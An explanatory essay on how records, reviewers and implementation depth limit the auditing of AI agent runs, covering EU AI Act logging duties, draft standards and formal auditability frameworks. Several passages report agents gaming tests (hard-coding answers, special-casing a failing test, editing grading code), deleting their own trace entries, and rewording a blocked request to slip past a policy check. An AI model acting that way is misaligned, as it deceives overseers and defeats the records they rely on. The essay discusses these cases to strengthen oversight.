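# How Records, Reviewers and Depth of Implementation Limit the Review of AI System Runs

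## What the review of a single AI run involves

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or an email service. A run is one execution of such a system on one task, from the instruction it receives to its last action. Someone may later need to establish what happened in a run, for example because a customer disputes a refund, a file has disappeared or a regulator has opened an inquiry. The reviewer, who may be a person or another model, normally did not watch the run and works from the record, which is everything anyone kept about it. An auditor is a reviewer who does this formally, against stated criteria.

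A reviewer can learn much of what a conventional program did from its source code. But an AI agent's next step depends on what the model produces at that moment, and a second run on the same instruction can take a different path, so the record of the first run is often the only account of it. That record can be very long. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that range from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with several sub-agents.

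### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer at a small firm has a failing automated test, which checks that the firm's software never refunds more than the customer paid. She tells a coding agent to fix the fault without editing the test, and to ask before it sends anything to the shared code repository. The harness is the software that passes messages between the agent's model and its tools, and it usually writes the record of the run as well. Kirgis and colleagues divide the traces of a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs, and the steps below follow that order.

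| Step | What happens | What the record can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer types her request; the harness adds standing instructions and a list of tools | Full text of the request and the standing instructions; the tools on offer; limits on time, cost and number of steps |
| Model reply | The model proposes to run the tests | The reply, with any reasoning text that came before it |
| Tool call | The harness runs the test command | The name of the tool and its exact arguments: which command, in which folder |
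| Tool output | The test program reports a failure | The complete output, including the error message |
| Edit and retry | A first edit fails because the file path is wrong; a second succeeds | Both attempts, the error between them, and the text of the file before and after |
| Approval | The harness displays the change and the developer clicks "approve" | Whose account clicked, when, what the screen displayed, and which change the click covered |
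| Finish | The agent sends the change to the repository and reports success | The final message, the repository's own identifier for the change, and the reason the run stopped |

Entries like these are of little use without metadata, the fields that give an event its context: the time, the model version, the user, the permission in force, and the version of the policy that applied. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example entry for an agent that emails documents. The entry includes the time, the agent's version number, the user's account, the tool, the recipient, and the permission the agent relied on, with the name of the server that issued it. It also has an identifier that links the event to entries in other systems and a hash of the attachment (a fingerprint that changes if the file does).

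The developer's test now passes, which could mean that the agent repaired the code properly, weakened the test, or found a later version of the code in the repository's history and copied the answer. Kirgis and colleagues collect published cases in which agents copied solutions from version history, returned hard-coded answers or modified the code that was supposed to grade them. The arguments of the edit call would show whether the agent changed the test file, but a log line with only the tool's name and the word "success" would not.

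Even a detailed record is weak on what the agent was given, and weaker on what the people involved did. The agent's inputs come from several parties, since the user writes the request, the operator configures the harness and the model's vendor may add instructions. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what input the agent received. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many consequential failures arise elsewhere, such as in unclear roles or in oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, the record of the developer's click shows that her account approved the change, but not whether she read it.

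### How it differs from testing, monitoring and certification

People who evaluate a model before release generalise from many runs on set tasks to learn what it can do or tends to do. They may read logs very closely, and much of what is known about how to read logs comes from them. The reviewer of a single run, however, has to reach a finding about that run, and a model that repairs 95 tests out of 100 honestly may still have cheated in it.

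During a run, a live monitor, human or automatic, can stop an action before it does harm, but has to judge it from the steps so far. Zhao separates three kinds of evidence: the configuration declared before a run, the steps recorded so far during it, and the record of the finished run. A configuration can show that the agent had permission to edit the test file, but the run record is needed to show whether it did.

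Certification is further removed from the review of a single run. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) summarises ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard in this area, as setting requirements for how an organisation establishes, maintains and improves its AI management system. The developer's firm could hold a certificate and still be unable to find out what its agent did in a given run.

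Testing, monitoring and auditing overlap, since all three can use the same log. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) nevertheless list auditability, validated deployment and runtime assurance as separate principles in the agent report that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety. They place auditability under design and development, ahead of testing and operation. This order makes sense because a reviewer cannot turn on logging after the run.

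### Concepts from financial auditing

Accountants have long had to judge events they did not witness from records that the interested party wrote, and several of their distinctions also apply to reviewing AI runs. ISAE 3000, a standard published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, governs assurance engagements other than audits of historical accounts. In these engagements, a practitioner examines a subject against criteria and reports a conclusion for others to rely on. Zhao explains that before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. "The agent did not change the test file" is a suitable criterion because it names an action and a file, so a reviewer can tell which records would be relevant. Two competent reviewers could apply "The agent behaved responsibly" to the same record and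 disagree without either making a mistake, which makes it unsuitable.

ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, requires evidence to be both sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. Forty pages of the model's reasoning text may still be weak evidence that a change reached the shared repository. One line from the repository server, which the agent cannot write to, would be much stronger evidence, and more reasoning text would not make up for its absence.

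ISA 315, the auditing standard on identifying risks of misstatement, distinguishes occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event that happened is in the record. To test occurrence, a reviewer picks an entry from the log, such as "sent change to repository, 10:14", and looks for its counterpart on the server. To test completeness, the reviewer has to start with the server's list of changes and check that each one has an entry in the log. If the server shows two changes from the agent and the log shows only one, the reviewer could not find the missing entry by studying the log alone.

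Completeness is also different from integrity, which means that nobody has changed a record since it was written. A log can be intact and still lack an event that was never recorded. Auditors therefore value an independent record, an account of the same run by a party or component that the audited system does not control. In financial audits, banks and customers routinely supply such records. Zhao notes that agents have no equivalent by default, because the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action.

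Zhao adds a third possible result, "undecidable", for claims about a run that the available records neither support nor contradict. If the harness recorded only the word "success" for the edit, and nobody kept the earlier version of the file, then the claim that the agent did not change the test is undecidable. Reporting a breach would then be as wrong as reporting compliance.

Zhao acknowledges that the borrowing has limits. The scheme leaves out materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), sampling, and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional audit would have to address. A finding that an agent broke a stated policy also does not establish who is legally liable for it.

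### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the most explicit legal duties on the subject. They apply to high-risk systems, which are either used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or biometric identification, or are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The coding agent above probably would not count as high-risk.

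The logging rules on the European Commission's *Article 12* page require that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. (A provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name; a deployer uses one under its own authority.) The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Everyone else has to work out which events are relevant, and the article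 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control. Someone who complains in the eighth month may therefore find that the log has been lawfully deleted. Even if the log still exists, they may have to collect parts of it from more than one company.

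According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In their analysis of that clause's legal implications, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the providers' duty as enabling awareness. A person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it prescribes no credential.

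These four articles ensure that some material for reviewing a particular finished run exists for a while, but none of them requires anyone to do the review.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, with a later date for Annex I products, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its recitals, the duties were postponed because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The amending law does not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

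It does narrow their reach in other ways. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A product launched in mid-2027 could therefore operate for years without any duty under Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit the logging and oversight requirements for some Annex I products where sector law already gives equivalent protection.

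### The logging standards

Much of the practical detail will come from two technical standards, neither of which was final at last report. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and ties it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one maps it to the Act's requirements. That mapping creates a presumption of conformity, which means regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard has met the corresponding legal requirement.

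VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrical engineering association, describes the drafts as they stood last December. The international draft covers logging during routine operation, automated monitoring, and intervention by a human overseer. Log entries should include error codes and messages, failed operations, retries, escalations, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft requires no fixed schema, but an annex gives a sample data structure. The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the draft, separates required from recommended information and lists a section on third-party access, which an outside reviewer would need. For the coding agent, VDE's list would capture the failed edit and the retry, but it has no specific entry for the arguments of a successful tool call, which would show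 whether the agent changed the test.

Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970 has been at stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026. Genorma's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-3* (2024), which covers a related standard, explains that at this stage the proof goes to the secretariat or an eight-week ballot on the final draft begins. The European draft went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. It may be approved faster than usual because the European standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to publish drafts in this programme without a formal final vote if the enquiry vote is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A companion draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a little behind, with its public enquiry in Germany ending on 7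 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

Laws and standards of this kind rest on a judgement about what prevents a sound finding, and there are three main views. The first is that the record is the main limit, because no reviewer can recover an event that nobody recorded, or safely rely on an account that the audited system wrote about itself. Others hold that the reviewer is the main limit, since a full and accurate record is of little use to a person or model who misreads it. And some argue that the main limit is how deeply an organisation has put its controls into practice, because an approval step or a logging rule that exists only in a policy document leaves nothing in the run to examine.

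## The view that the record is the main limit

In the coding run discussed above, the harness logged only "success" for the edit, and nobody kept the earlier files. The agent may have repaired the refund code, or it may have deleted the failing part of the test. Both would leave the same line in the log, so a more experienced reviewer or a more capable model would be no better at telling which happened.

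The core of the case for treating the record as the main limit is that better training cannot help reviewers recover an event that nobody recorded. This is true however good reviewers are, so people who hold the view can accept that reviewers often misread logs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable without "auditability", meaning that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to establish whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. People who write technical standards have run into the same limit. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) quotes a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. According to the draft, "no check of records can answer" whether the system logged everything that mattered.

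### Why ordinary logs fall short

Most agents keep logs, often long ones, but developers usually design them for debugging. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes this kind of logging from producing audit evidence. Programmers add log entries wherever they might help a colleague during an incident, in whatever format is convenient, and nothing guarantees that the entries are complete. An audit record has to let someone reading it much later, perhaps with access to only some of the files, determine on whose authority the system acted.

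Tallam therefore proposes one record per decision, always with the same fields: the whole chain of people and agents through which the authority passed, the decision itself, the policy clauses behind it, whether each component carried it out, identifiers that link it to related records, and a cryptographic seal. The set of records must also let an auditor tell whether a record is missing or no action occurred. In a debugging log, a gap usually looks the same in both cases.

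The developer in the refund example would not need most of these fields. She remembers allowing the agent to send changes to the repository that morning, but a reviewer three months later would not know she had done so.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for the same difference in 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Traces of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of the documents, but only 6 clearly showed where a check came before a consequential action, and only 4 showed that whoever checked the result was independent of the agent. They point out that a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which user request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted it or whether it contained private data. Their figures cover only what the documents disclose, and a system may have controls that its document doesn't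 mention. They also chose the documents for their detail, and one person did the primary coding.

### The five parts of a finding

Nian and colleagues work out what a record should contain by starting from the finding an auditor wants to reach. They write this finding as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict under a stated policy, r is the responsible party, and σ is the protection on the evidence. Each element depends on a different property of the system, and they define two measures for each property.

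| Slot in the finding | Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; total length of the phases it misses |
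| ν, the verdict | Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record can establish it |
| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the person who started the task; average length of the chain recovered |
| σ, the protection | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Grade of protection; time needed to verify it |

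Coverage and fidelity both matter because a record can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the coding run had four relevant actions, and reconstructing each one takes five fields: tool, arguments, output, time and user. A log with an entry for each action has a coverage of 4/4. If each entry contains only the tool and the time, the log's fidelity is 2/5, and the reviewer cannot tell what the agent did to the test file.

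Context is easier to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and emails someone outside the company. The log contains the query and the email but leaves out that a policy check blocked the agent's first version, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those phases, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage measure does not distinguish an approval that never took place from one that nobody recorded. To tell these apart, the harness might have to write a marker at the start and end of each phase.

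A log can also fail to show who was responsible for an action. One agent may give a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. If the log contains only the second agent's call, the auditor can see who made it but not who set the task or which add-on the agent chose.

Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible finding needs all five dimensions, since a finding that lacks one is either incomplete or untrustworthy. They do not prove that five are enough. A run counts as auditable when seven of the ten measures reach thresholds chosen separately for each deployment, and the paper gives no guidance on how to choose them. Two companies could therefore both call their agents auditable and mean very different things.

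### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework's main formal result is a proposition about the third slot. It covers rules that a machine could check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". According to the proposition, such a rule is undecidable for a run if one of the fields needed to decide it is missing from the record of every step that could help, including the approval steps.

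The proof takes two lines. A rule can be decided from the record only if every field it needs appears somewhere in that record. One needed field is missing, so the rule cannot be decided from the record. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule.

Missing fields have large practical consequences because they are usually missing by design. If the harness's log format has no place for the identifier of the change that an approval covered, no log from that harness will contain it. Reviewers then cannot check any rule that depends on that identifier in any run, however many entries the log has.

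As stated, the proposition is too strict for rules with several parts. If a rule requires an email to have prior approval and to stay inside the company, a recorded outside address proves a breach even if the log has no approval field. The missing field only prevents the reviewer from confirming that an email complied. The difference between proving a breach and proving compliance matters once a claim covers many actions.

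### Four grades of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection on a record from 0 to 3:

- Grade 0, none: people can change entries without anyone detecting it.
- Grade 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together.
- Grade 2, hash-chained: each entry has a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry makes the later ones stop matching.
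- Grade 3, signed: someone signs the entries or batches of them with a digital key, which lets an outsider verify them without relying on the original system.

In the system that Shaw studied, the fingerprint of entry i is h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) ‖ e(i)), a standard hash of the previous fingerprint joined with the new entry. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

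The grades concern alteration, and even the highest does not establish that the log is complete. Shaw gives the example of an agent that receives permission to refund 450 dollars and issues the refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain still verifies, because removing the newest entries from a valid chain leaves a shorter valid chain. An auditor finds no record of who authorised the refund and no sign in the chain that entries are missing.

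Shaw also produced this failure in an experiment, using a service that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. He set its database to confirm each write before the data reached the disk, then crashed it. Over five trials, the database lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, yet every chain still passed verification. He could detect the loss only because the client programs had kept their own list of the answers they received. The same crash lost no decisions with the database's default setting.

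A party that holds both the whole log and the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again without being detected, unless someone outside has an earlier fingerprint to compare it with. A signature also doesn't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed.

### What makes a claim checkable

Companies usually make claims about more than one action. They say that a person approves every external email, or that the agent logs everything it does. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao extends the framework from single actions to claims of this kind. (The two papers share several authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.)

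Zhao defines a claim as auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. All this must be settled before any verdict, so neither side can choose the reading that suits the evidence.

Neither "our agent is safe" nor the much more precise-sounding "a person approves every external email" meets the definition. Zhao imagines a firm that makes the second statement about an agent that summarises documents and emails them, and rewrites it as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Under that policy, each such email must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's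 hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out.

The new version can be checked, but it is narrower. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Someone who hears that an auditor "supported" the firm's statement therefore needs to know which version the auditor tested.

The auditor can find the claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. It is contradicted if the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each action conforms to the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

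### The email example in five states

Zhao works through the March claim in five states of the evidence. The records were constructed for teaching and don't come from an actual agent run. In them, the agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and hashes each attachment.

| State | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
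|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Configuration only | Not yet available | Not yet available | March claim undecidable |
| B, email tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | User approved that grant for the same recipient and hash | Delivery with matching recipient and hash | This email complied |
| C, email tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete for the period, no grant that covers the email | Delivery to an outside address with matching hash | This email broke P-7; March claim contradicted |
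| D, email tx-31 | No grant and no linking identifier | Lost for that hour | Contains no grant | Undecidable for this email |
| E, a fourth email | Signed log verifies but has no entry for it | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable for this email |

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. They let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and they include an approval step. The auditor can use the settings to judge the design, but can't tell from them what the agent sent in March.

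State B is an example of good evidence. The server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and hash. The finding rests on three records from three writers. But it covers only one email, and the March claim would still need a match for every other delivery.

In State C, the agent sent an attachment to a press address after someone confirmed it in the chat window. A quick reader might mistake that confirmation for the approval P-7 requires, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the agent's own interface wrote this entry. Under the draft identity standard the firm follows, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". This one email is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month. The finding does not establish whether the user wanted to send the email, and she may well have.

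In State D the auditor again finds no grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. In State C the log was complete, so a missing entry meant that there had been no grant. Here there may have been a grant whose entry was lost with the log, and Zhao says that reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

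A signed log can mislead even when it passes verification. In State E, the agent's log verifies and contains three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that sent the email, might show which of these happened.

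### Why an agent's own log can never support the claim

A short proof generalises State E. Suppose the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid grants, and its log contains a and b. The claim that every email had a grant is true. Now suppose the agent also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is now false, but the log still contains exactly a and b.

A reviewer who has only this log cannot tell the two situations apart, so they must give the same verdict in both. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if c exists and "contradicted" would be wrong if it does not.

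The same argument applies to a log of any length. If the claim appears to hold on a log, the agent could still have committed one violation that it did not record, which would make the claim false without changing the log. So nothing the audited party could put in its log would justify "supported". Signatures and hash chains do not change this, because the signatures on a and b verify in both situations. An outside party that holds fingerprints of the submitted entries does not help either, since nobody submitted c.

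Zhao's model assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents any, so the result holds even for an agent that writes nothing false. Omission is a realistic worry. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and did so unprompted when it raised their reward.

An independent gateway's record can show whether the agent sent email c, because the email would have to pass through the gateway. To show that c broke the policy, the auditor also needs a complete log of grants in which no grant covers c. That email and log can be enough to contradict the claim that the agent complied, but supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the auditor needs independent records that would have exposed any violation, wherever it occurred.

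Zhao reasons from this that agents add three conditions to ordinary audit practice. The first is coverage, which requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, typically a record that the audited party does not write. Few agents have such a record at present, and the harness was the only writer in all sixteen frameworks examined in *Hearsay* (2026). The second is that authorisation must be bound to the action's arguments. A record that someone clicked "approve" does not show which recipient or attachment she approved, so the approval has to name them. The third is that an auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient, because an agent might still find a route around the gateway.

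The proof does set a very high standard, since a rule passes only if it never returns "supported" for a false claim. Many reviewers would accept a lower standard, but they would still need an outside record to know how often the harness leaves things out. If the harness's logs had matched such a record in a thousand earlier runs, for example, a reviewer could reasonably think that the log of the next run was probably complete.

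### Counting the actions that nobody recorded

Theodoro's own work more seriously challenges the idea that nothing can be learned about what nobody recorded. He uses capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. It uses the overlap between incomplete lists of the same population to estimate how many members are missing from all of them.

Suppose a database's final state shows 100 actions and the activity logs contain 80 of them, which suggests that the logs record about 80% of all actions. If the logs also contain 40 actions that left no trace in the final state, the estimated number missing from both is 20 × 40 / 80 = 10. In general, the estimate is the number of actions found only in the final state, times the number found only in the logs, divided by the number found in both.

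Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while he shut down and restarted the components that carried the logs. On average, about 7% of the actions were missing from every log. In 269 of 277 trials, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions. He excluded 23 other trials for technical faults, most of them apparently connected with a laptop sleeping or running on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which is too low to show that the method met the standard he had set in advance.

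An auditor can sometimes establish that records are missing, and roughly how many, but the estimate does not identify the unrecorded actions. If the estimate for the coding run is one unrecorded change, the reviewer learns that the log is incomplete but not whether the change touched the test.

The method also depends on a record of the final state. With the two activity logs alone, only 10 of the 277 intervals contained the true number, because the same outage removed the same entries from both. The method can fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the operations that the final state could not reveal. The intervals then contained the true number less than 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before. An agent that concealed particular actions could cause this kind of loss. The estimate therefore weakens the claim that unrecorded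 events leave no trace, but it does not refute Zhao's proof.

### What Article 12 leaves open

Even if the firm's email agent counted as high-risk under the AI Act, so that Article 12 applied, the article would not require everything Zhao asks for. An auditor of the March claim needs the recipient, the attachment's hash and the grant, recorded by at least one writer other than the agent. Article 12 mentions none of these fields, and it does not require anyone outside the system to keep a second record.

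Article 12 covers both recruitment software and medical devices, and no list of fields could settle every claim someone might make about them. Compliance with Article 12 therefore does not establish that a reviewer could check a particular statement about a particular run. To find out, someone still has to write out the statement and identify the records needed to check it.

More detailed guidance does not necessarily close the gap either. According to Zhao, the minimum audit fields in the draft identity standard include the action the agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still leave P-7 undecidable for every email. Zhao proposes guidance that each deployment should name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

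The proposal also has limits. Even with a second writer, a grant shows that somebody approved a recipient and a file, but not what that person understood when approving them.

### What better records cost

Nian and colleagues cite measurements from Aegis, a tool some of them built, to answer developers who might object that writing all this down would make agents too slow. Aegis sits between the model and its tools, checks each call before it runs, and produces a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so a user would not notice the delay.

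That figure is enough to answer the general objection to recording at the point of action, but it may not cover the strictest version. Nian and colleagues list its components as extracting the call's content, the network round trip, classification and the policy check. They do not mention waiting until the record is safely on disk, the step that mattered in the refund example. The paper also includes no independent replication of the result.

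Shaw measured a service that does wait to save each decision before it answers, and that gives no answer if it cannot save the decision. He interrupted it with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network failures and full storage. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the record. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when traffic was light, and one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became long. That is enough for almost 600 agents if each makes a tool call every ten seconds. The tests ran on one laptop, so a production system could be faster or slower.

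The more awkward drawback is that a strict system stops working when its record-keeping does. If the database is down, the agent cannot issue refunds. Customers of Shaw's service can instead choose to let the call go ahead, and the client program then records that it ran without a decision. That may be sensible for looking up an order, but it is harder to defend for paying out money.

Strict recording also creates a new way to misread the log. In the fault tests, the service recorded 287 decisions for requests that got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. Under the strict setting, a client refuses the call in both cases. The log would then contain permission for an action that never took place, so a reviewer cannot assume that a recorded action was carried out.

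### Privacy and retention

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a run also contains a lot of information about people. Shi and DiFranzo warn that rich logs can expose workers' actions, users' content, passwords and other credentials, and private records to developers or auditors who don't need them. For the coding agent, a full record would include everything the developer typed, any real customer data used in the failing test, and probably parts of the firm's source code.

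Selective recording can reduce the problem. For example, an auditor can check P-7 without opening the attachments or needing anyone to keep them. If the hash in the grant matches the hash at the gateway, the file that went out is the one the person approved. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views for developers, auditors and affected people, all linked to the same action identifier so that the accounts cannot diverge.

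This works only if somebody knows in advance which claims will matter. The firm's hashes would settle a dispute about whether a person approved the file, but not a later complaint about what was in it. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as possible compromises, but say they have not established which of these leave a record good enough for an audit.

Deleting old entries raises a similar difficulty, because removing them from a hash chain can make it impossible to verify the rest. A firm may have to erase personal data, and EU law lets it discard most logs after six months. According to Tallam, the firm must either keep cryptographic proofs for the deleted entries or accept a date before which nobody can check whether the set is intact. The proofs preserve evidence that the chain was whole but not the deleted content, so a claim about those months may still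 become undecidable.

### Rules about meaning

All the results so far concern rules that a machine could check from fields, but many of the rules people care about most are not of this kind. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. They leave as an open problem which rules of this type could ever be decided from a record.

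An agent might send an email that contains no name, address or account number, but mentions a customer who runs a bakery, recently had twins and is suing her landlord. A stranger in another country could not identify her from these details, but someone who lives in the same small town probably could. Whether the agent disclosed identifying information therefore depends on what the recipient already knew, which lies outside the run. A developer also could not list the revealing details in advance, since each may be harmless until it appears with the others.

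A harness could add a field with a classifier's output, such as "no identifying information found", but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the classifier was right. The firm could also replace the rule with one that an auditor could check from the fields alone, for example that no file from the customer folder may leave the company. This rule would block harmless files and would not stop the email above, because the agent typed those details itself. Keeping the full text would give reviewers the right material to read, but two careful reviewers could still judge it differently.

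## The view that the reviewer is the main limit

Suppose the harness in the coding run had kept everything: the request, every tool call with its arguments, and the text of each file before and after. The failing test asks for a refund of 120 dollars on a purchase of 100 and expects the program to pay 100. According to the record, the agent left the test file alone and added a line to the refund code that pays 100 if the request is 120 and the purchase was 100. The test now passes, but a customer who asks for 130 will still get 130.

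A reviewer who cannot read code would find an untouched test, a passing result and a recorded approval, and would probably report that the agent had done its job. A programmer would notice the special case almost immediately. Both have the same complete and accurate record, so only the difference in their knowledge can explain why the first reviewer gets it wrong.

The argument that the reviewer is the main limit starts from examples like this one. Evidence is useful only as far as its reader can understand it, so a firm that doubles the detail of its logs gains nothing if nobody who reads them understands the extra detail. People who hold this view can accept Zhao's proof about agents' own logs, because it concerns what a perfect reviewer could conclude, and actual reviewers may fall well short of that.

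Reviewers also affect how much evidence there is to read. The auditor in Zhao's email example could find the unrecorded fourth email only by knowing to ask for the mail gateway's log. A less experienced auditor could have checked the signatures on the agent's log, found them valid and stopped. Some failures that look like gaps in the record are therefore failures to ask for a record that another party holds. But no amount of skill would have helped if the firm had no gateway.

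The reviewer's judgement matters more in long runs. Nobody reads several thousand steps with equal care, so the reviewer has to decide which steps deserve attention, and a poor choice can leave the decisive one unread.

### The skills that a run review needs

At a minimum, a reviewer must be able to read logs and code. The reviewer of the coding run has to follow a tool call from its arguments to its output, compare the two versions of a file, and work out what the changed line would do with other inputs.

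Knowing how models fail is a separate skill, and many good programmers lack it. In its closing message, the agent might describe the special case as a corrected refund limit, and a reviewer used to honest colleagues might accept that description. A reviewer who knew of cases like those Kirgis and colleagues collected would run the repaired program with a few other amounts.

A reviewer may also lack knowledge of the domain. Suppose the agent had made an honest repair that caps each refund at the price paid. A customer who paid $100 and got $60 back last week could still claim another $100. The code would pass the test and a programmer might approve it, but someone who has handled refunds would ask what happens after a partial one.

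Auditors are trained to weigh evidence. In Zhao's case of the lost server log, a skilled programmer without this training could easily report a violation because no grant was on file, when the correct finding was "undecidable".

A finding depends as much on the reviewer's independence as on their skill, and independence has more to do with the reviewer's position. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, then agrees to a narrow scope, tests those same controls and issues a favourable report. Customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. She argues that the real test of independence comes when an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope.

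Few people have all of this. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, from assurance professionals, who have experience with governance, internal controls and evidence. In her view, neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. She runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in formal requirements for assessors. Her distinction still fits the refund example, where the programmer and the auditor would each probably miss what the other catches.

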